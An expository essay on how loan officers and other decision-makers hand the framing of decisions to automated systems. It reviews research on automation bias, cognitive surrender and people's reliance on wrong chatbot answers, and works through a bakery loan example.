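# Deliberative displacement: how people hand over the framework of a decision to automated systems, and how interfaces can keep them deciding

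## The parts of a decision and where automation enters

Deliberative displacement occurs when a person keeps the formal right to decide, but an automated system settles what the question is, which options to consider, what matters and how much. The term is not established, but researchers have studied parts of the subject under other names, including automation bias (following a machine's cue instead of checking for oneself), cognitive surrender (adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny) and human oversight.

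Engineers were already writing in the 1970s about how to split control between people and computers, including for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Software can now do more of the work. For example, a bank's computer that once returned a number can now collect the documents, write the analysis and draft the recommendation, leaving a person to sign.

### A loan application, taken apart

Suppose a bakery owner asks a bank for a five-year loan of £40,000 to fit out a second shop. A loan officer has to say yes or no, but that answer depends on several other choices, and an experienced officer may make most of them without noticing.

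- The question. "Will the baker repay?" is one question. "Would this loan leave the baker better off?" is another, and so is "Is there any loan the bank should offer here?" The same applicant can get a different answer to each.
- The options. Besides yes and no, the officer could offer a smaller sum or a longer term, ask for a guarantor, or invite the baker back with six more months of accounts.
- The criteria and their weights. Repayment record, cash flow and security are the usual ones. Two officers can agree on the list and still disagree about how much a missed payment four years ago should count.
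- The evidence. The officer might admit the accounts, the credit file and the business plan, and might or might not visit the first shop.
- The stopping rule, meaning the point at which the officer knows enough to choose.
- The verdict.
- Later review, when someone checks how the loan turned out and whether the bank should lend differently. The view here is lopsided: the bank learns which of its borrowers defaulted, but it rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

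The decision framework is everything on the list before the verdict, and it often determines the outcome more than the verdict does. An officer who considers only the full £40,000 on standard terms, and sees roughly a one-in-five chance of default, may well refuse. A colleague with the same accurate information who also considers a smaller loan may lend £25,000.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

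Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four kinds of work a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. At the bank, acquisition means pulling the baker's credit file and statements. Analysis turns them into figures such as a ratio of income to repayments or an estimated chance of default. Selection is the choice between approving, refusing and referring the case upwards, and implementation is sending the letter and releasing the money.

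Each stage of a decision can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the degree can vary between stages of the same system. One bank might collect the documents automatically, leave the analysis and the choice to the loan officer, and release the money automatically once the officer clicks to approve. At another, the officer might gather the papers by hand and type the figures into a form, after which software picks the verdict. Lending is partly automated at both banks, but only the first officer decides whether to make the loan. An older scheme, still influential, does not capture this difference because it rates a whole system on a single scale of ten levels. A single scale also implies that more automation must mean less human control.

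Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a guide for designers. They wrote that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. They therefore proposed judging a design first by its effect on human performance, then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the harm a bad outcome would cause.

Their list begins with acquiring information, so it has no separate stage for posing the question or choosing the criteria. In practice, someone settles these while building one of the other stages. For example, whoever chooses the fields on an application form determines which evidence will be considered, but may think of the job as form design.

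In 2025 Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke applied the idea to AI tools in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, focusing on analysis and selection. They describe four levels, from least to most automated. At the first, the software only asks the officer questions and offers no analysis. At the second, it assembles evidence for and against each option but recommends nothing. At the third, it analyses the case and recommends a verdict, while the officer supervises. At the fourth, it decides alone.

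They complain that designers who intend to support a person's analysis often automate it instead. The software's reasoning runs separately from the officer's. The officer starts from a finished output and works backwards to see whether it makes sense, which is a different task from working forwards through the baker's accounts. The paper is conceptual and has no experiment of its own, so it identifies a risk without measuring how common it is.

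### What a risk score already contains

A risk score gives the loan officer one number, such as an 18% chance of default, and leaves the selection to the officer. It appears to take over less of the decision than the other tools do, but the number depends on somebody's definition of a good or bad loan. A developer uses that definition to label past loans, then fits a model that weights the borrowers' characteristics to tell the two groups apart.

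Suppose a bank defines a bad loan as one whose borrower falls 90 days behind within a year. Somebody chose to predict default rather than profit, although a customer who pays late and incurs fees may earn the bank more than one who repays early. Somebody also chose 90 days rather than 30. And one year is a short window for judging a five-year loan. A loan to a shop that struggles for its first ten months and then thrives may count as bad, while a loan that defaults in its third year counts as good.

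The next part is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes from yes to no. Let *p* be the chance of default, *G* what the lender gains if the borrower repays and *L* what it loses if the borrower does not. Lending pays on average when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the bank would gain £6,000 in interest or lose £24,000, the threshold is 6,000 / 30,000, or 20%, so the baker, at 18%, gets the loan.

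If the bank also counts the harm that a default would do to the baker, and puts it at £10,000, the loss rises to £34,000, the cut-off falls to 15%, and the same baker with the same score is refused. Counting what the baker would earn from a successful second shop raises the cut-off again. Data on past borrowers cannot settle whose gains and losses to count. A bank that programs a cut-off into its software has made that choice for every officer who uses the software, whether or not anyone discussed the choice.

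The score also narrows the options. It applies only to a £40,000 loan on the terms in the application, so the officer can't use it to assess a £25,000 loan unless someone runs the model again.

### Ranked lists, chatbots and agents

A ranked list turns a question about one applicant into a question about many. Say the branch has sixty applications this month and money for twenty. Software sorts them, and the officer begins at the top. The order determines which files get a careful reading, and if the money runs out at number twenty, everyone further down is in effect rejected because of their rank, perhaps without the officer opening their file. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives the examples of a credit officer with a risk score, a recruiter with a shortlist and a procurement director with ranked suppliers, each of whom approves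 the outcome after a system has filtered what they see. The examples are ordinary, but this is an opinion piece and does not measure how often this happens.

With a chatbot, how much of the decision the officer hands over depends a good deal on what they type. An officer who types "Check whether the cash-flow forecast allows for the rent increase" hands over one piece of analysis. Asking "Is this a good application?" hands over nearly everything, because the officer has not defined "good" and the chatbot has to use some definition. Its reply will probably list strengths and weaknesses, and in doing so supply the criteria, an implied weighting and a verdict. The officer can ask for a different weighting only after noticing the implied one.

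An AI agent takes over more of the decision. It is a system, now usually built on a language model, that receives a goal and works through the steps towards it, using other software as needed. An agent told to assess the baker's application might retrieve the accounts, look up competing shops nearby, build a forecast, and write a credit memo that ends in a recommendation. It chooses the sub-questions, the evidence and the comparisons, and its own procedure determines when it stops searching. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to agents, treats the breadth of a request as one of the main ways delegations differ, since an agent given a broad objective may have to break the task down itself. A loan officer who receives the finished memo may have only the verdict left to supply, out of the seven parts of the decision.

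Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish tasks by how easily someone can undo them. Executing a trade calls for tighter control than drafting an email. By that rule, a bank should let agents write credit memos well before it lets them release money. The rule is a sound way to limit accidents, but it protects the framework less, because most of the framework takes shape in the memo.

### How common these systems are

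British financial firms seem to be following roughly this pattern. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered it in full, 80% used AI agents to support decisions and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). No more than 9% used agents, or planned to use them within a year, for sensitive acts such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The figures also don't distinguish between kinds of "support", which could include both a tool that checks arithmetic and one that writes the whole memo.

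The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 32% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a week in August 2026, but that figure counts any use, including tidying up an email.

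### Automation bias, overreliance and judgment calls

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The officer shows it by approving the loan because of a low-risk score when the accounts on the desk show that the bakery has just lost its largest customer, or by never opening the accounts because no warning appeared on the screen.

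Overreliance means accepting automated advice that is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley classed it as a misuse of automation and linked it to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Researchers can measure overreliance only where a right answer exists. For example, if the software misreads £12,000 of monthly takings as £120,000 and the officer accepts the figure, anyone can find the mistake by checking the bank statement.

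A judgment call is a choice where the evidence supports more than one defensible option, so the decision depends on priorities or assumptions. Most decisions involve both facts and judgment calls. The bakery's takings are a fact, but whether an 18% chance of default is acceptable, given what the loan could do for the baker and what a default would cost, is a judgment call on which two careful officers could disagree. If one of them simply adopts the cut-off in the bank's software, a test that counts wrong answers will record no error.

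## What it means to hand over a decision framework

Deliberative displacement has no settled name, but several writers describe something close to what happens when a loan officer simply adopts the software's cut-off. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use "AI delegation" for cases where a person takes an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced thought. This covers both accepting a wrong figure and adopting the AI's version of the question. Walton comes closer in *The Decision No One Authored*, arguing that a person can have the power to override a system and be answerable for the outcome, yet still inherit the "evaluative frame" the decision depends on. In Walton's terms, such a person controls the system's operation but is not the author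 of the frame.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest uses "displacement" for something harmful that goes with lost skills and hidden human contributions. She separates it from replacement of mental work, which is roughly neutral, and enhancement, which supports human abilities. Here the word needs a more neutral sense, because if deliberative displacement were harmful by definition, nobody could ask whether it does harm.

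### Three conditions

Deliberative displacement occurs when all of these hold:

- An automated system settles at least one part of the decision framework, such as the options or the criteria.
- The person has not examined that part.
- The person still counts as the one who decides.

A system settles a part of the framework only if its choice is used in the decision. A chatbot that suggests asking for a guarantor settles nothing if the officer ignores the suggestion. Software that assesses only the full £40,000 settles the options if the officer never thinks of a smaller loan. The definition applies to each part separately, so an officer may choose the evidence with great care but leave the one-year window in the risk score to the system, never having thought about it.

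Examining part of a framework takes more than seeing it. A loan officer may see "threshold: 15%" on the screen every day for years without examining it. To do that, the officer has to recognise that the threshold could have been different and consider whether it suits the purpose. The officer doesn't have to build a new threshold from scratch, and one careful examination can cover many loans until circumstances change.

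The condition about who decides excludes full automation. If software refuses the baker and no bank employee is involved, there is no human decider whose thinking could have been displaced. *The Cost of Convenience* (2026) criticises research on language models for assuming that users keep their agency as long as they keep formal control. Displacement is one way that assumption fails.

Whether displacement has occurred also depends on whose decision one looks at. If the bank's credit committee argued about the cut-off for a month, people examined it, and the officer who applies it without thinking is part of an ordinary division of labour, which may be sensible. But if the committee left the cut-off at the software vendor's default, nobody at the bank examined it.

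The baker has no say in either case. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional using the system, when the person subject to the decision also needs to be able to understand, question and reshape it. This criticism is fair, and the definition does not address it, because an officer can examine every criterion and still leave the baker with no way to object.

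### Delegation, offloading and surrender

People often hand over parts of decisions deliberately. Cosmos Institute's *Authors vs. Characters* gives the example of a driver who uses cruise control on the highway but not in city traffic, and so uses judgment to decide where to delegate it. A credit manager does the same by comparing a model's record with the officers' record on last year's small loans, then letting the model handle anything under £5,000. This is deliberate delegation rather than displacement because the manager has examined what the model does. The essay also raises the possibility that offloading the capacity to decide what else to offload is particularly dangerous. A manager who asks a chatbot which decisions to leave to it has partly offloaded that capacity.

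Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish two further ideas, cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender. They start from a familiar model in psychology, in which System 1 is fast and intuitive and System 2 is slow and deliberate, and add System 3, the automated reasoning of software outside the brain. They then trace the routes a person can take from a stimulus, such as a question, to a response. Each route appears below with an example from the bank.

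| Route | Path from question to response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | The officer likes the look of the accounts and says yes |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt or conflict, then System 2 | The officer notices a dip in takings and works through the accounts |
| Cognitive offloading | System 1 or 2, then System 3, then System 1 or 2 | A chatbot totals the rent increases and the officer puts the figure into a forecast |
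| Cognitive surrender | System 1 briefly, then System 3, then perhaps System 1 | The officer skims the file, asks a chatbot for a verdict and adopts it |
| Autopilot | System 3 | The officer passes on the software's verdict without looking at the file |
| Hybrid routes | Various loops | The officer checks a verdict before adopting it, or adopts it and finds reasons afterwards |

In offloading, a person keeps reasoning and uses the tool for a limited part of the task. In surrender, the person stops deliberating and adopts the tool's answer as their own. Shaw and Nave do not consider surrender inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice available.

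Surrender depends on how much a person thinks, so someone can avoid it and still undergo displacement, which depends on what their thinking leaves out. An officer might spend an hour applying criteria that a chatbot supplied, checking every figure but never asking why those criteria were on the list. System 2 is busy throughout, so this looks like offloading, but the chatbot has settled the criteria. The reverse can also happen. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people often copied wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. They surrendered an answer but had little of the framework to hand over, because the puzzles had already fixed the question and what would count as correct. In office work, surrender and displacement probably tend to occur together, because a ready-made verdict already has criteria built into it.

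### Degrees of delegation to a language model

In *From delegation to moral abdication*, Mühlhoff (2026) grades these uses of language models by how much judgment the user delegates and how much control the user keeps over the body of knowledge the model draws on. He classifies them by looking at actual prompts and workflows. Sorting them by sector or type of task would miss that two uses can look alike on the screen but differ a good deal in what the user has handed over.

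The loan officer can delegate judgment and control of the sources separately, as four prompts show. "Add up the takings in these statements" delegates little judgment and keeps the sources in the officer's hands. "What rent do bakeries usually pay in this town?" also delegates little judgment, but the officer may not know where the figure comes from. "Using only the attached accounts, tell me whether to lend" delegates the judgment but leaves the officer in control of the sources. "Should a bank lend to a bakery in this town?" hands over both the judgment and the choice of sources.

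Mühlhoff calls prompts "delegation artifacts", by which he means that they show how a user has divided the work with the system. His case studies are automated grading in education and the termination of contracts in public administration. In both, he argues, interfaces and institutional framing can hide how much judgment people have delegated. He concludes that use is ethically defensible only if it remains tool use, where the person controls the knowledge base, judges independently, and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Without those conditions, delegation threatens to become what he calls moral abdication.

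His two questions are good for finding places where displacement is likely. They can't quite establish that it has happened, because a prompt shows what the officer asked for and not what the officer thought about the reply. Someone who types "tell me whether to lend" and then spends the afternoon questioning the answer may end up examining all of it. The officer's prompt also won't show any standing instructions from the bank's supplier, which may tell the chatbot to favour applicants with property.

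### Automation bias and trust in an expert

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a person shows automation bias only if there was accessible evidence against the automated cue. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with effort, recognise that it contradicts the cue. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may therefore show automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if there is no contrary sign.

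Jovchevski and colleagues divide the bias into a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which people consider it and follow the system anyway. In one of their examples, a loan officer thinks a small-business applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't very confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with that kind of income, but defers because the system has usually been accurate. If the decision turns out wrong, the researchers would call it biased, because the officer had good reason to trust the system less in that case.

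A cut-off of 15% is harder to challenge. It expresses a view about whose losses to count, so no document on the officer's desk contradicts it. Displacement can therefore happen without automation bias. An officer can also show automation bias about a plain fact, such as the bakery's takings, without handing over the framework. The two overlap when the officer leaves the accounts unopened because the software raised no warning. The officer has then missed contrary evidence, and the software has in effect determined which evidence was considered.

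People let others set the framework for their decisions long before software existed. A baker who hires an accountant may accept the accountant's view of what matters without questioning it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that delegation to a doctor or lawyer is partial, open to challenge and subject to accountability, whereas a language model may give one complete answer through opaque reasoning, with no professional liability.

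The contrast is not absolute, since many patients never challenge a doctor and a chatbot will produce alternatives for as long as anyone asks. Human advisers and chatbots differ more clearly in how they get their authority. An accountant has a qualification and a recognised field, so the baker would not expect the accountant's views on whether a second shop would make for a happy life. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how AI systems can acquire informal authority because users believe they are more competent. This authority has no obvious limits. A chatbot will answer questions about tax and happiness in the same tone, so the baker gets little warning that the subject has moved from facts to priorities.

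### Value capture and axiological displacement

A framework can also change what a person cares about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024), a philosophy paper, describes a couple on a long-planned European holiday who turned down operas because they offered too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the daily goal on their fitness trackers. The paper defines value capture in three parts. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit and usually simplified version of some value. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

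The capture may be hard to spot from what people say. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people's stated values stay the same, but a metric replaces the criteria they use in practice. An academic still sincerely claims to care about truth and understanding, but judges each article by its citations. Similarly, a loan officer could still believe in local business but rate each year's work by the average risk score of the loans.

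Value capture does not require automation, since a printed league table of law schools can cause it. It affects a whole domain, often slowly, whereas displacement can happen in one afternoon, over one loan, and leave the officer's values unchanged. The two ideas also differ on informed consent. For Nguyen, a person who knowingly and willingly adopts a metric unaltered is still captured. He compares this to clicking "agree" on a phone's licence, where the consent is real but the user has almost no control over the details. The harm he emphasises is poor fit, because institutions design metrics to be easy to count at scale, not to suit anyone's particular life. Displacement ends once the person has examined the criterion and accepted it. A walker who thinks hard about step counts and then adopts them unaltered as the goal of exercise therefore meets Nguyen's definition of value capture but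 not the definition of displacement.

Caroline Gans Combe's "axiological displacement" concerns whole societies. According to the blog post *The Quiet Collapse of Judgment*, she introduced the term in a 2025 paper that draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. It refers to a change in what a society recognises as valuable, caused by people delegating more and more judgment to autonomous systems. The worry applies even when the systems decide correctly. The post raises the good objection that earlier tools changed judgment without impoverishing it. Spreadsheets, for instance, let many more people compare scenarios. The blogger replies that those tools created new occasions for judgment, whereas this kind of delegation removes them. That reply is a prediction about how people will use AI, and it may or may not prove right. Many small displacements might add up to a shift in a society's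 values, but a study of individual decisions could not establish this.

### Hard cases

An officer who uses a calculator to work out a monthly repayment has already chosen what to calculate and why, so the officer hands over none of the framework. Shaw and Nave give calculator use as an example of offloading. An "affordability calculator" on a lender's website comes with part of the framework already decided, because someone else has chosen which household costs it counts.

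Shaw and Nave also class satellite navigation as offloading, but some uses of it meet the definition of displacement. A route planner that minimises time applies a criterion the driver did not choose. A driver who knows this and is late for a meeting has examined the criterion, if only for a second, and that is enough to avoid displacement. But a driver who would gladly take ten minutes longer to avoid the motorway, and has never noticed that the planner ranks routes by time, meets all the conditions for displacement. The definition therefore makes displacement very common and mostly trivial. That seems acceptable, because how much a case matters depends on the stakes, which are easier to judge separately than to build into the definition.

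Suppose a branch manager asks a chatbot for criteria to decide which applications need a senior colleague's opinion. The chatbot lists six. The manager deletes two, gives another more weight and adds one about seasonal trade, remembering a florist whose accounts looked poor every August. The criteria are now the manager's own. Nguyen's account supports this, since he excludes values that a person takes from elsewhere and adapts. He also excludes metrics that people use as stand-ins for what they want, as long as they check and revise those metrics.

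However, a manager can revise the criteria without examining them, for example by changing "financial resilience" to "financial strength". Even a manager who carefully weighs all six criteria may never ask what a seventh would be, in which case the chatbot has still determined which criteria were considered.

A reviewer who approves a correct verdict without reading the file is a clear case of displacement, although no count of overreliance would include it, because the verdict is correct. Parsons (2026) argues in *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought* that AI supports thinking only if it sustains judgment that is accountable and open to revision, even when the final outputs look equally correct. This reviewer has formed no judgment to explain or revise. If the file belongs to a baker who calls to ask for reasons, or who loses the lease on their first shop next week, the reviewer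 has to start from the beginning. By contrast, a colleague who reads a random tenth of the files, knows the system's error rate and has decided that the rest don't need reading has delegated on purpose.

In the last case, a person studies the AI's framework, tries out a rival one and ends up agreeing with every item in the AI's. Their verdict may be the same as if they had accepted the framework unread, but there is no displacement. Cappelen (2026), in *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?*, argues that nobody else can decide for a person, on reflection, that a view is true, good or their own.

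The influences on a person's reflection still matter. Jovchevski and colleagues describe theories of autonomy that require people to be able to reflect and to endorse their beliefs through a process free of influences that subvert it, such as manipulation. A person who tests a chatbot's criteria only against objections from the same chatbot may think hard about them without examining them much. It is unclear exactly when reflection is independent enough, but ten minutes with a sceptical colleague would probably help more than another hour with the chatbot.

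### Three practical tests

The first test is whether the decision would have changed if the system had leaned the other way on priorities. If the software had instead reported that the bakery was bankrupt, any sensible officer would have decided differently, but only in response to the evidence. The two leanings should therefore use the same facts, and both should be defensible. For the baker with an 18% chance of default, they could be cut-offs of 20% and 15%.

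An officer can't decide the same case twice with a fresh mind, so the test works best on groups. Suppose a bank gives all its officers the baker's file and randomly assigns each officer to one cut-off or the other. If *A* is the share who approve under the 20% cut-off and *B* is the share who approve under the 15% cut-off, the effect of the lean is *A* − *B*. If *A* is 70% and *B* is 40%, the effect is 30 percentage points. Chance variation aside, at least three in ten officers would then approve under one cut-off and refuse under the other. The true share could be higher, because officers who react against the software cancel out some of those who follow it. The test doesn't show whether the officers examined the cut-off, and some may have thought about it and agreed.

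It can help to ask whether the person can give reasons for this part of the framework and name an alternative. Reasons alone are weak evidence, because the system may have supplied them along with the verdict. Shaw and Nave also include after-the-fact rationalisation among their routes and warn that people may come to believe an AI's reasoning is their own. An alternative is harder to fake, particularly one that the system never mentioned. An officer who says "we could count the harm to the baker, and then I'd refuse" has clearly considered the cut-off. Some experienced people weigh things well but explain them badly, so a poor answer is only a reason to look closer.

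The remaining test is whether the person can change the criteria, which depends on the workplace as much as the person. The software may not let anyone change the weights, or people may have no time to change them, or changing them may be risky. Jovchevski and colleagues cite physicians who face pressure when they want to prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. These physicians may be flagged as overprescribers and could even lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict behaviour but preferred using them because it lowered their own professional risk.

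A judge may study an automated tool, be able to say what is wrong with it, and follow it anyway. That judge is still thinking, so an on-screen prompt to reflect for another minute would change nothing. If the judge has no real power to depart from the tool, the arrangement is nominal oversight, and the remedy is to give the judge that power. An officer who could change a tool's weights with two clicks, but has never considered whether to, needs a different remedy.

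## How often people accept a wrong answer from a machine

Researchers can plant an error in a machine's advice, such as a misread figure for a bakery's takings, and count how many people accept it. The results vary too much to give a general rate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues found that the share of people who accepted a false answer ranged from 6% to 96% across conditions. Much of the difference came from how sure people were initially and whether anyone told them how earlier advice had turned out.

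### Missed warnings in a flight simulator

The classic experiments come from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulator using only the flight instruments with people who also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

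The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. When the computer did not flag a problem, students using it responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Researchers call this failure to respond an error of omission. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, which students using the computer made about 65% of the time, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

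*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, and traces the omissions to the presence of the aid rather than to general carelessness. It also reports that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the consequences of a missed event are.

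Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They attributed it largely to attention, since people doing several tasks at once tend to shift their attention away from whatever the machine is handling.

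Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A second crew member made no difference to either. Training may have helped only with commission because a wrong instruction gives trained people something to check, while a missing warning does not. A trained loan officer may question an odd risk score but still not check the applicant's accounts when no warning appears.

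### Reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Unlike a cockpit aid, which issues short alerts, a chatbot explains its answers, and people can question it. Shaw and Nave, who proposed the idea of cognitive surrender, studied reliance on a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

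Each puzzle came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. People could consult it as much or as little as they liked, and they typed in their own answers. Because the chatbot's wrong answers were assigned at random, harder puzzles or weaker participants cannot explain the results.

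Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference a little.

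The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and they consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it gave wrong answers. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where they could have received one. Some of them would have made the same mistake without help, since the wrong answer was also the one that people tend to reach unaided, and the group working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage.

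Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not reliably less confident. In Study 3, which asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, people were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

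In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the countdown cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when the chatbot was wrong. Hurried people with an accurate chatbot did much better than unhurried people on their own. The countdown did not make people follow faulty advice more often (72.3%, against 74.6% without it). But it made people who rejected that advice more likely to get the puzzle wrong anyway, presumably because they had too little time to work it out.

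In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Of 450 people recruited online, about half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty chatbot answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5% right, compared with 30.7% in the other group. People with the same payment and feedback but no chatbot got 64.2% right, so the faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

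People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to accept them.

Shaw and Nave count it as surrender when someone follows a faulty answer and as offloading when someone corrects it. Of the faulty answers people saw, 73.2% led to surrender and 19.7% to offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave infer how people thought from what they typed, so someone who checks the faulty explanation line by line and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, and someone who ignores the chatbot out of stubbornness and happens to be right counts as having offloaded. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about what people do with wrong answers, but weaker evidence about how much thinking they have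 given up.

### How accurate the AI has to be

The results of Study 1 can be used to work out when access to the chatbot helps on average. Suppose it is right on a share *q* of the puzzles. People with access then average 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) per cent, and people working alone average 45.8%. The two are equal when

*q* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%.

Above that level access helps, even though people follow most of the wrong answers they see. The same sum for Study 3 gives different thresholds:

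| Group | Correct alone | Correct with accurate AI | Correct with faulty AI | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The Study 3 figures are rougher because each person did only one puzzle alone. Still, they suggest that people who do well on their own need a better machine for it to help them.

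The calculation makes several assumptions, and the weakest is that people would consult and follow the chatbot equally often regardless of its accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton's *when better ai makes oversight harder* describes contrary research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which suggests that the rarer an AI's errors are, the harder and costlier it becomes for an organisation to motivate people to look for them. If people checked so little that their score on faulty puzzles fell to 20%, the Study 1 threshold would rise to 51%.

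The sum also assumes that errors fall at random. If a bank's software assessed tidy accounts perfectly but failed on seasonal businesses, which the loan officers understand well, it would do more harm than its average accuracy suggests. The sum treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for loans, where one bad approval can wipe out the interest on several good ones.

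When a chatbot is very accurate, the main problem on puzzles like these becomes failing to consult it, rather than believing its wrong answers. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the formula predicts that people with access would get 69% of the puzzles right. Of the 31 points they lose, about 2 would come from following wrong answers and about 25 from puzzles on which they never consulted the chatbot. The second figure assumes that people who don't consult it do as well as people working alone. In Study 2, the people who rarely used the chatbot did perform much like people without it.

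### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether answers were right or wrong, but not whether people would rather have given no answer. A loan officer can hold off on deciding by referring a case upwards or asking for more accounts. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) make this criticism of Shaw and Nave in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people to address it.

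Marcoccia and colleagues asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. People could leave an answer blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. In much of the research, a drop in independent judgment may only reflect sensible reliance on an adviser that is usually right. Using questions the model would almost always get wrong removes this ambiguity.

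In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined to answer: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: people could ask a live AI | No | 36% / 6% | not reported |
| 1b: people could ask for a stored AI answer | No | 44% / 3% | not reported |
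| 2: as 1b, plus confidence ratings | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3: as 1b, with a reminder of the payment at each question | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

In every experiment, people with access to AI almost never answered "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They answered more questions than people on their own but got fewer right, so the AI also turned some answers that would have been right into wrong ones. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people on their own and 75.9 for people with the AI.

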